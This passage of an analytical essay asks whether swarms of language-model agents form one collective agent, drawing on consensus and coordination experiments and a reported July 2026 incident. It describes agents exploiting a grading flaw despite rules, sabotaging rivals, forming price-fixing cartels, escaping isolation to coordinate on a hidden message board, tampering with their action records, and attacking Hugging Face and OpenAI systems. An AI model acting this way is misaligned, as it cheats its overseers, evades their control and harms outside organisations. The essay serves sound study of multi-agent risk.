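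Whether the web of firms has a goal of its own doesn't change the harm in the story, but it does change the remedy. If only the firms have goals, a limit on every firm's water use would remove the advantage of ignoring how much water they use, although each firm would still look for its own loopholes. If the web has a goal of its own, it would reorganise its members to get round the limit.

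## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Critch's production web is a story about whole companies, but researchers can now connect hundreds of language-model agents and record what they do. The agents in such a group may agree without working together, or work together without the group having any aim beyond theirs.

### Agreement on something that doesn't matter

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) describes an experiment with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Fifty agents each support one of two options, called k and z, and nothing depends on the choice. Half the agents start with each option. At every step, the software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the others with the option each supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have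 no memory of earlier steps, receive no reward and are not told to agree.

In 20 runs for each model, groups of fifty GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always became unanimous, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. One formula closely described the choices of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. If m is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z, the chance that an agent picks k is about

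P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the "majority force", because it measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with a majority force of zero ignores the list and in effect tosses a coin. The table shows what happens in a group where 60% of the agents support k, so that m is 0.2.

| Majority force | Chance that the next agent picks k | Effect on the majority |
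|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | It tends to shrink |
| 1 | 60% | It stays about the same |
| 3 | 77% | It tends to grow |

A growing majority doesn't always become unanimous, because agents occasionally pick the unpopular option. With a majority force of 2, an agent that sees everyone else supporting k still picks z about 1.8% of the time. A group of 30 therefore has about half a dissenter on average and is often unanimous, while a group of 1,000 has about 18 dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that unanimity requires a majority force above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also fell as the group grew.

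Agreement therefore broke down at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the study, so its limit is unknown. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these figures with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly maintain a social group without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships to maintain and only had to read a list.

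All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and their limits may have come from trouble with long lists. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that the majority force of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did not decline as the list grew. GPT-4o's did, but not when Itkin added the total for each option to the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues had thought the effect was social because the models showed no similar decline on simple counting tasks. Itkin also uses a weaker standard for consensus, a lasting majority. DeepSeek's majority force, for example, stayed at about 1.9, enough to keep about 97% of a large group on one side but not to make it unanimous.

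Even perfect agreement of this kind isn't a goal, because choosing between k and z had no effects the agents could adapt to. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient", not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

### When the group overrides its members

Language models do have preferences between options that mean something. They picked "yes" over "no" so often that De Marzo and colleagues had to use meaningless letters and swap them at random. In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. They added a bias, h, to the formula:

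P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

An agent with a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2 toward option A would pick A 69% of the time in an evenly divided group. If 90% of the group supported option B, the agent would pick A only 8% of the time, so support for A would fall below its initial 10%. A group of such agents would settle on A from an even split but could stay with B if it started with that 90% majority.

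Groups of fifty agents based on Google's Gemma 3 27B behaved this way when they chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on self-identification, but when 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every run ended there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's bias was strong enough that groups settled on renewable energy from any starting split. More than 60% of the opinion pairs for this model fell in the range where a group can get stuck.

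The researchers also added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion on gender. The other fifty switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 left, although none of them remembered the earlier rounds. De Marzo and colleagues call the result "misaligned", meaning only that the group holds an opinion it would not have reached from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful.

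The group kept its position after the pressure ended because each agent could see the others' choices, which were the group's only memory. A magnet similarly stays magnetised after the field that magnetised it is removed. This explains the group's apparent determination much more simply than a goal would, and it predicts when the group will switch.

Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems* (2026) describes biases that arise from interaction and vary in strength and form as the group grows. Its senior author, Andrea Baronchelli, says in an article from City St George's that the group size at which the change occurs depends on the model and the decision. A test of ten agents may therefore not predict how a hundred will behave.

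Agents can also act alike without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same model, that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their first branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", probably because they shared a model and a task, not because they had a plan. De Marzo used meaningless letters and swapped them randomly, which rules out this explanation for the agreement on k or z.

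### Coordination in a guessing game

Agents do worse on some tasks when they behave alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents tried to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Each agent proposed a whole number in each round, then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents were playing.

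Suppose the target is 303. If all ten agents guess 30, the total is 300, which is too low. If they all then guess 31, the total is 310, which is too high. If all the agents keep matching each other's guesses, they can go back and forth like this forever, because ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 303, they have to guess different numbers, for example three guessing 31 and the other seven guessing 30.

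Riedl wanted to distinguish groups whose members complement one another from groups whose members merely move together. Suppose two agents each guess high or low. If the second agent always copies the first, and the next total is too high whenever they guess high, either guess alone is enough to predict whether the total will be too high. But if the next total is too high exactly when the two agents guess differently, knowing one guess doesn't help with the prediction, and knowing both makes it perfect. Riedl calls information that only the combination provides "synergy".

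One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the whole group with the score

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

Here V is the amount by which the group's total misses the target, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive when the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each Xₖ gives separately. Agents that move together lower the score, because the sum counts the information they share once for each of them.

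Riedl compared the scores with scores from records scrambled in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but destroyed any alignment between agents.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each also received an invented identity with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the last condition, agents received personas and were also told to think about what the others might do and how their own guesses might affect the group.

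Across all the groups in each condition, Riedl found more synergy than chance would explain. The finding depends on pooling many groups, because the evidence from single groups was weak. On the test above, only about 3.5% of groups had a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

The clearest difference between the conditions was in Riedl's test of how well three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error. The guesses had predictive value only when the agents had been told to think about the others, and not in the plain or persona conditions. Those agents also differed most consistently in what they contributed. Personas gave them different habits to start from. For example, one agent cited its experience of corralling cattle as a reason to begin near the middle. Riedl interprets the results to mean that thinking about the others turned these small differences into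 stable roles.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the groups that looked most like teams did not clearly perform better. But groups did tend to succeed more often when they had both synergy and enough overlap to keep their members working toward the same target. Three other capable models also showed synergy, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly alternated between guesses that were too high and too low.

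This coordination was partly designed and partly emergent. The goal was designed, because Riedl gave every agent the task of hitting the target. The general tendency to coordinate was also at least partly designed, since the prompt told agents to consider one another. But nobody decided which agents would guess high or low, so that division of roles was emergent, as when a sports team works out its own positions after the coach tells it to win.

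### Dividing up larger jobs

Anthropic has observed this kind of coordination in practical work. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. They built tools and learned to look for particular types of flaw, although nobody had assigned them specialities.

When the agents used the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. This comparison favors the group, which produced about four times as much text and could search anywhere. About half of the flaws it found were outside the areas where the separate agents had to look. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the amount of text produced. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both methods found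 more flaws than using either alone.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic next had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. A group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups combined few of their changes, partly because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their changes, but their games were also bad.

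Anthropic tried three ways of organising the agents: telling them to form teams, assigning types of team in advance, and making one agent chief executive. Which one it used made little difference. Riedl's prompt changed how ten agents guessed numbers, but Anthropic's instructions about organisation did not make large groups good at building something whose parts depend on one another.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice to make, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while other facts, each given to only one agent, favoured the right one. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This limits what an observer can predict by treating the group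 as one agent, because the group often acts as if it lacks facts that its members have.

### A swarm that split

A 2026 Google DeepMind study came closer to testing common purpose, though its researchers meant only to observe how agents collaborate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They could use a public message board, private messages and a library that automatically displayed every proof the grading program accepted. Their instructions said that the proofs must be genuine and that cheating would earn no credit.

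In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grading program and used it to get false proofs accepted. Other agents found these proofs in the library, worked out the method and used it too. Within 27 minutes, the grading program had accepted proofs for all 34 remaining problems. Clark gives the share of agents that responded in each way.

| Group | Share of the swarm | What its members did |
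|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and protested or warned others |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working without learning of the flaw |

The rules of the contest gave agents an incentive to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem went permanently to whoever submitted the first accepted proof. Honest agents could spend a long time on a problem and then lose it to a false proof. Some agents that switched to cheating also saw that nobody was punishing the cheats, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

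Some whistleblowers warned other agents, filed reports or proposed repairs, and some demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. One announced a boycott and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored honest competition. Nobody had told the agents to police one another. They sent their complaints through a channel they thought reached the organisers, but no person was reading it during the run. The agents could not remove false proofs themselves.

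No single goal predicts all this behaviour well. The swarm filled the library with false proofs, which it would not have done if its goal had been to find real ones. Some members also asked the organisers to take credit away, which does not fit a goal of gaining credit by any means. An observer would predict more accurately by considering the cheats and the whistleblowers separately. This split counts against treating the swarm as one agent, even though its members shared a model, a task and a library.

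A company can have whistleblowers and still be an agent, but companies usually have rules for settling disputes, and this swarm had none. Among the agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to exploit it and 14 exploited it. The 14 still prevailed because the software awarded each problem to the first accepted proof. Someone who saw only the final scoreboard, which showed all 71 problems as solved, might have wrongly concluded that the group was unified.

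The spread of cheating still shows how much a group can change without a common goal. The library gave the agents a shared memory, and they could see from the grading program what worked, so one agent's discovery soon affected the whole contest. Clark compares the episode to a flash crash. Agents also used the same channels to discover and challenge the fraud, so closing those channels would have removed a safeguard as well as the route by which cheating spread. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

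### Rivals that make a deal

Agents find it even harder to reach a common goal when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this test 120 times for each model, with each run lasting four hours. All the models began to sabotage rival work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

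In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one run, the agents whose languages lost gave up their original instructions and let the winner take over. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing members make a sacrifice for a group decision. Neither the pricing programs nor the firms in Critch's story made such a sacrifice.

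The contest still doesn't show a shared goal. The winning agent had planned to propose performance measures that looked neutral but would favour its own language. Each agent may have accepted the contest because it offered a better chance than endless conflict. After the contest, the remaining work served one agent's instructions. The agents had found a way to settle a dispute, which a group needs in order to act as one, but they had not formed a new goal.

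*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports similar patterns in a wider range of settings, in which agents competed for resources, passed work along a chain or made decisions together. Without being told to, the agents sometimes behaved as if they were colluding, conformed to the group, deferred to authority or failed in their assigned roles. Safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent this. The findings strengthen the case for testing whole groups, but an agent can conform or defer without the group having a goal of its own.

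### What the experiments leave untested

Researchers gave the agents a goal in the experiments on coordination and purpose, but not in those on agreement. None of these studies gave connected agents only narrow, separate tasks, identified a goal that belonged to the group alone, and then tested whether the group would keep pursuing that goal after its usual route was blocked. Riedl's measure uses only records of what the agents did, so it cannot replace the interventions that causal abstraction requires.

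These experiments also did not test selection on whole groups. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a market in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute. The agents gradually specialise, and on several tasks, groups of weaker agents have outperformed a stronger system working alone. This shows that rewards can organise agents without a central controller, but the rewards go to individual agents for contributions to tasks that people chose. Testing selection on groups would involve copying whole groups that performed well, discarding the others, and looking for goals that nobody had specified.

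The runs were also short. The DeepMind agents ran out of problems in under an hour and a half, and Anthropic's game builders worked for 12 hours. A group's goal should be able to outlast particular members, so researchers could run a longer experiment, replacing the agents one at a time to test whether the newcomers adopted the same goal. They would need to keep the old messages and files in some groups and delete them in others to test whether the goal depended on those records.

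Such an experiment would also need a comparison with unconnected agents running the same model on the same tasks. Suppose the kettle shop's programs were language-model agents and kept bringing back kettles after an engineer blocked each route. If agents working alone chose kettles just as often, the preference would come from the model rather than from the connections between agents.

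## Whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident formed one agent

In July 2026, a group far larger than any in these experiments formed by accident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

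The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The isolation had failed, and some agents had tampered with the records of their actions.

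### How the group organised itself

Each agent had to extract a piece of data from a target program by exploiting one particular weakness. The people who wrote the test estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, which they had not intended. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The agents soon found a shortcut that gave the right answer to any of the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, much of the group spent the next few days looking for ways around the supposed check.

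About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the first agent and a much larger budget, which let it run for longer. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became the group's main coordinator. It split the work into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator.

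The agents also made rules. Shared work had an owner, and an agent could "VETO" another's proposal or call for a "HOLD". In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger who controlled access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea.

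The attack grew out of this research. The agents were looking for data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scoring worked. After one of them found a way in early on 11 July, hundreds left their other projects to help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. At about 1:30 the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group had ended their runs. By then the group had lost all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main organisers. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

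### Work that one agent could not do

The group could learn things that no member could learn alone. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it never saw what the scoring program did next. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents stopped. Most of these programs failed, but eventually one agent, with help from about half a dozen others, managed to send back the beginning of the command that started the scoring. In *Agency and agents*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes this as building "an enduring cooperating system" that went beyond any individual agent's work.

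Such experiments could make an agent fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay. A recruiter told it that the result would help hundreds of others and that the agent's own chances were already ruined. The agent concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", and apparently agreed to go ahead.

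These sacrifices are the best evidence for a collective agent, because a single agent controlling 1,200 bodies would have risked the ones with the least to lose, as the recruiters tried to do.

But most of the volunteers gave up less than they seemed to. Many had seen the shortcut answer and believed that this alone would disqualify them. One volunteer still had a very large budget, but before agreeing it reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". If an agent expects to fail, a slight preference for helping others is enough to make it volunteer.

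The agent that first proposed the reporting programs made the opposite choice. It had prepared a more ambitious version to run when it submitted its answer, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the program would be useful only in the less than 5% of cases where the shortcut didn't work, and that the risk to its own task might be over 20%. If 200 other agents could have used the result, the possible gain was up to 0.05 × 200 = 10 tasks, against an expected loss of about a fifth of one task. A single agent acting for the whole group would probably have taken the risk.

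### Whether the group had a goal of its own

The group's main aim was to find a general way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the tasks as instructed, and most of its members already had this aim individually. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board therefore brought together agents that already had similar aims.

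METR used AI models to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
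| To get shared tools or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To restart its target program | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The two most common reasons would make sense for an agent working alone. About a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others, which is the most likely candidate for a new goal. The agents had no instructions to help one another, and some did work that didn't benefit their own tasks. If they acquired this goal by reading the board, it came from interaction. It still wouldn't be an emergent goal in the strict sense, because individual agents had it and wrote about it in their reasoning.

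A whole can show emergent agency without having an emergent goal, and the message board is some evidence of this weaker form. Nobody outside the group assigned the work, appointed the coordinator or wrote the rules about holds and vetoes, and these arrangements affected what hundreds of agents did.

### Which description predicts more

An observer who treated the group as one agent would have correctly predicted that it would pool its discoveries, protect shared files and move its effort to a better route when one opened.

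As a single agent, they would also have made many mistakes. The coordinator repeatedly had to tell the others to avoid duplicate work, and one member asked for objections to a risky proposal but allowed only 40 seconds for a reply before going ahead. A single agent wouldn't need to instruct or consult itself this way. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored holds. One accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

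Alternatively, the group can be treated as many agents with three things in common: each wanted to pass its own task, most believed in the imaginary check, and they tended to help and copy their peers. This account predicts that they would pool discoveries, because posting a message took little effort, and rush to join the attack, because almost every agent that joined wanted information about the scoring. It also predicts the duplicated work and the broken holds. One agent's reason for continuing the attack combined two of the three common elements: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

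This model has more parts than the single-agent model, but it makes fewer false predictions. It fits the long projects least well, where an assignment could pass through several agents and still serve its original purpose. For those projects, it might be better to treat the coordinator and the agents working under it as one agent that lasted a day or two. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way around the scoring.

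### What happened when something blocked the group

An agent should also find another way when its usual one fails. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm "changes approach when a door turns out to be locked". The agents often did this in the smaller steps. For example, when Hugging Face rejected them as bots, several looked for workarounds and shared what they found.

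The evidence from larger setbacks is less clear. On 6 July, before the test restarted, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software on which earlier agents had been leaving messages, which erased the messages. By 8 July a new message board was running. Anderson uses this as an example of how removing swarms could favour the most persistent ones. But METR's timeline suggests that the group did not survive. The new board's founder belonged to a later batch of agents and worked out for itself that it could leave messages. It did not know about a separate board that other agents had made about five hours earlier. Similar agents in a similar situation kept having the same idea, like the 18 agents in Anthropic's experiment that gave their code branch the same name.

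Activity on the board fell sharply when so many agents stopped on 12 July. A well-established company can replace its managers, but this group did not quickly rebuild the attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the group also lost many of its ordinary members, and Hugging Face shut out the survivors a day later. Some survivors waited for access to return. Others, with a new coordinator, went back to breaking into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access. This could be one group changing its plan or several agents returning to an older project.

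The best evidence that something outlasted the group's members dates from after 13 July, the last day METR's investigation covered. A later set of agents rediscovered the message board and began to sign messages as the earlier ones had. Agents can learn a technique from a message board without adopting the goals of those who wrote on it, and METR did not study the later agents, so we don't know whether they also took over the earlier group's aims.

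Persistence of this kind could be dangerous even if no collective agent exists. Redwood Research argues in a blog post that unauthorised coordination could cause lasting harm while most models remain short-sighted. For example, harmful ideas could spread to later models, or agents could gain a permanent foothold inside an AI company.

### How far anyone designed it

OpenAI built the individual agents and gave them goals, but it did not plan or permit the group they formed. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task, and many noted in their reasoning that it was not. OpenAI also made some choices that unintentionally helped the group form. It let some agents run for days and, according to Anderson, turned off monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

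Training may explain why the agents so readily worked for one another. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks an important cause was "subagent training", in which a model learns to do tasks that another model assigns. A model trained to accept assignments from a legitimate coordinator may also accept them from an unfamiliar agent on a message board. One agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." If OpenAI is right, training selected for this deference, but the deference was meant for groups that the company had planned.

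Training may also have favoured the use of message boards. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May. If agents that used the boards scored better in training, training would have strengthened the habit. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so this is only a possibility. Such training would have selected individual agents for joining groups, whereas honeybees were shaped by selection on whole colonies.

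Other cases suggest the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer maintainer of public software to accept harmful code. Copies of the model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately found a shared place to leave information. Anderson considers this case less serious and thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, though he says this needs confirming.

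A simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena provides better evidence about causes. In it, Anthropic's Claude models formed price-fixing cartels, lied, and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training the models to run a business and to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

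In an earlier case, people designed the group of agents. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. The hackers divided their campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to separate Claude agents. Together, the agents did something that each might have refused to do, but the goal was the hackers'.

### A swarm, a hive or a tribe

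Commentators disagree about what to call the group. Anderson offers two overlapping explanations of why the group behaved worse than its members. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or we could consider the swarm an agent in its own right, with worse aims than its members. He cites work by Shen and colleagues which found that organisations of AI agents often act less ethically than the same model does alone. That finding fits both explanations. The agents' reasoning supports the first more directly, because some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

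Anderson also argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents with large goals need help, so they have more reason to recruit than agents with modest goals, which can often succeed alone. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents looked for help because they were stuck, but they still had the modest goal of passing a test.

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, who also led the experiments on hidden incentives, compares AI swarms to bees, saying that a colony's members work for the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". The comparison fits the agents' division of labour better than their interests, because a worker bee passes on her genes mainly through the colony, whereas OpenAI gave each agent its own task. About 95% of the agents ran the same internal research model, which helps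 to explain why they understood one another's terse messages so quickly. But copies of one model can still compete, as Anthropic's agents did when the company gave them conflicting instructions.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, says that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, as he defines it, each member responds to its neighbours, like a bird in a flock. A tribe has shared norms, ideals that lead members to make sacrifices, and institutions that preserve its ways. He matches the agents' holds and vetoes to norms, their risky experiments to ideals, and their signed messages to institutions.

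Morris's description of a tribe fits the board better than the image of a flock does. But people in a tribe have their own aims and quarrel about them, so a tribe need not be a single agent. Morris also says that the behaviours emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as in human evolution. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned how teams work, including the idea of a veto, from human writing, and had perhaps learned to take orders in training.

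*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, November 2026) uses the term "unruly swarm" for a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by making each agent safe separately. The term avoids the question of whether the agents form a single mind. In the paper's example, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. This resembles the DeepMind contest, where honest agents lost credit to cheats. The Hugging Face case fits the term less neatly, because many of the agents were already misbehaving before they met.

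In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (October 2026), Christian List said that a group agent must represent the world, have goals and act on them, and that a crowd moving through a public space does not meet these conditions. The message board gave the agents a shared picture of their situation, and they could act. Whether the group had goals is doubtful, because a goal held by most members is not necessarily a goal of the group. List also asks how anyone could sanction an AI system that causes harm. A court can take a company's assets, but this group had none, and most of its members had stopped running before anyone outside it knew what they had done.

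The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", but that does not make them one agent. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, in War on the Rocks, warns against attributing loyalty or a fear of death to them, and notes that some agents refused to join the attack. The words may still have mattered, because an agent that thinks of itself as part of a collective may be more willing to follow it. *When models identify as a swarm* argues that a model's view of its own identity deserves attention.

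### What the records cannot settle

Almost all the records METR examined came from agents that had used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of others, and without their records we cannot tell how much the board changed the agents that used it. Perhaps similar agents that never found the board were just as ready to attack an outside company but lacked the means.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI models to read the records, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They warn that these models made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Any such exaggeration would make the group look more like a single agent than it was.

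An experiment would distinguish between the two descriptions better than further reading. Researchers could rebuild the board in a sealed environment, wait until the agents had organised themselves, and then convince each agent that it had already passed its own task. If the agents were mainly working for themselves, the projects would soon fade. If the group kept recruiting, assigning work and replacing lost coordinators, the case for a collective agent would be much stronger. Researchers would have to use other models, at least for now, because OpenAI has deactivated the model that most agents in the incident ran on and says that even its own researchers cannot use it.
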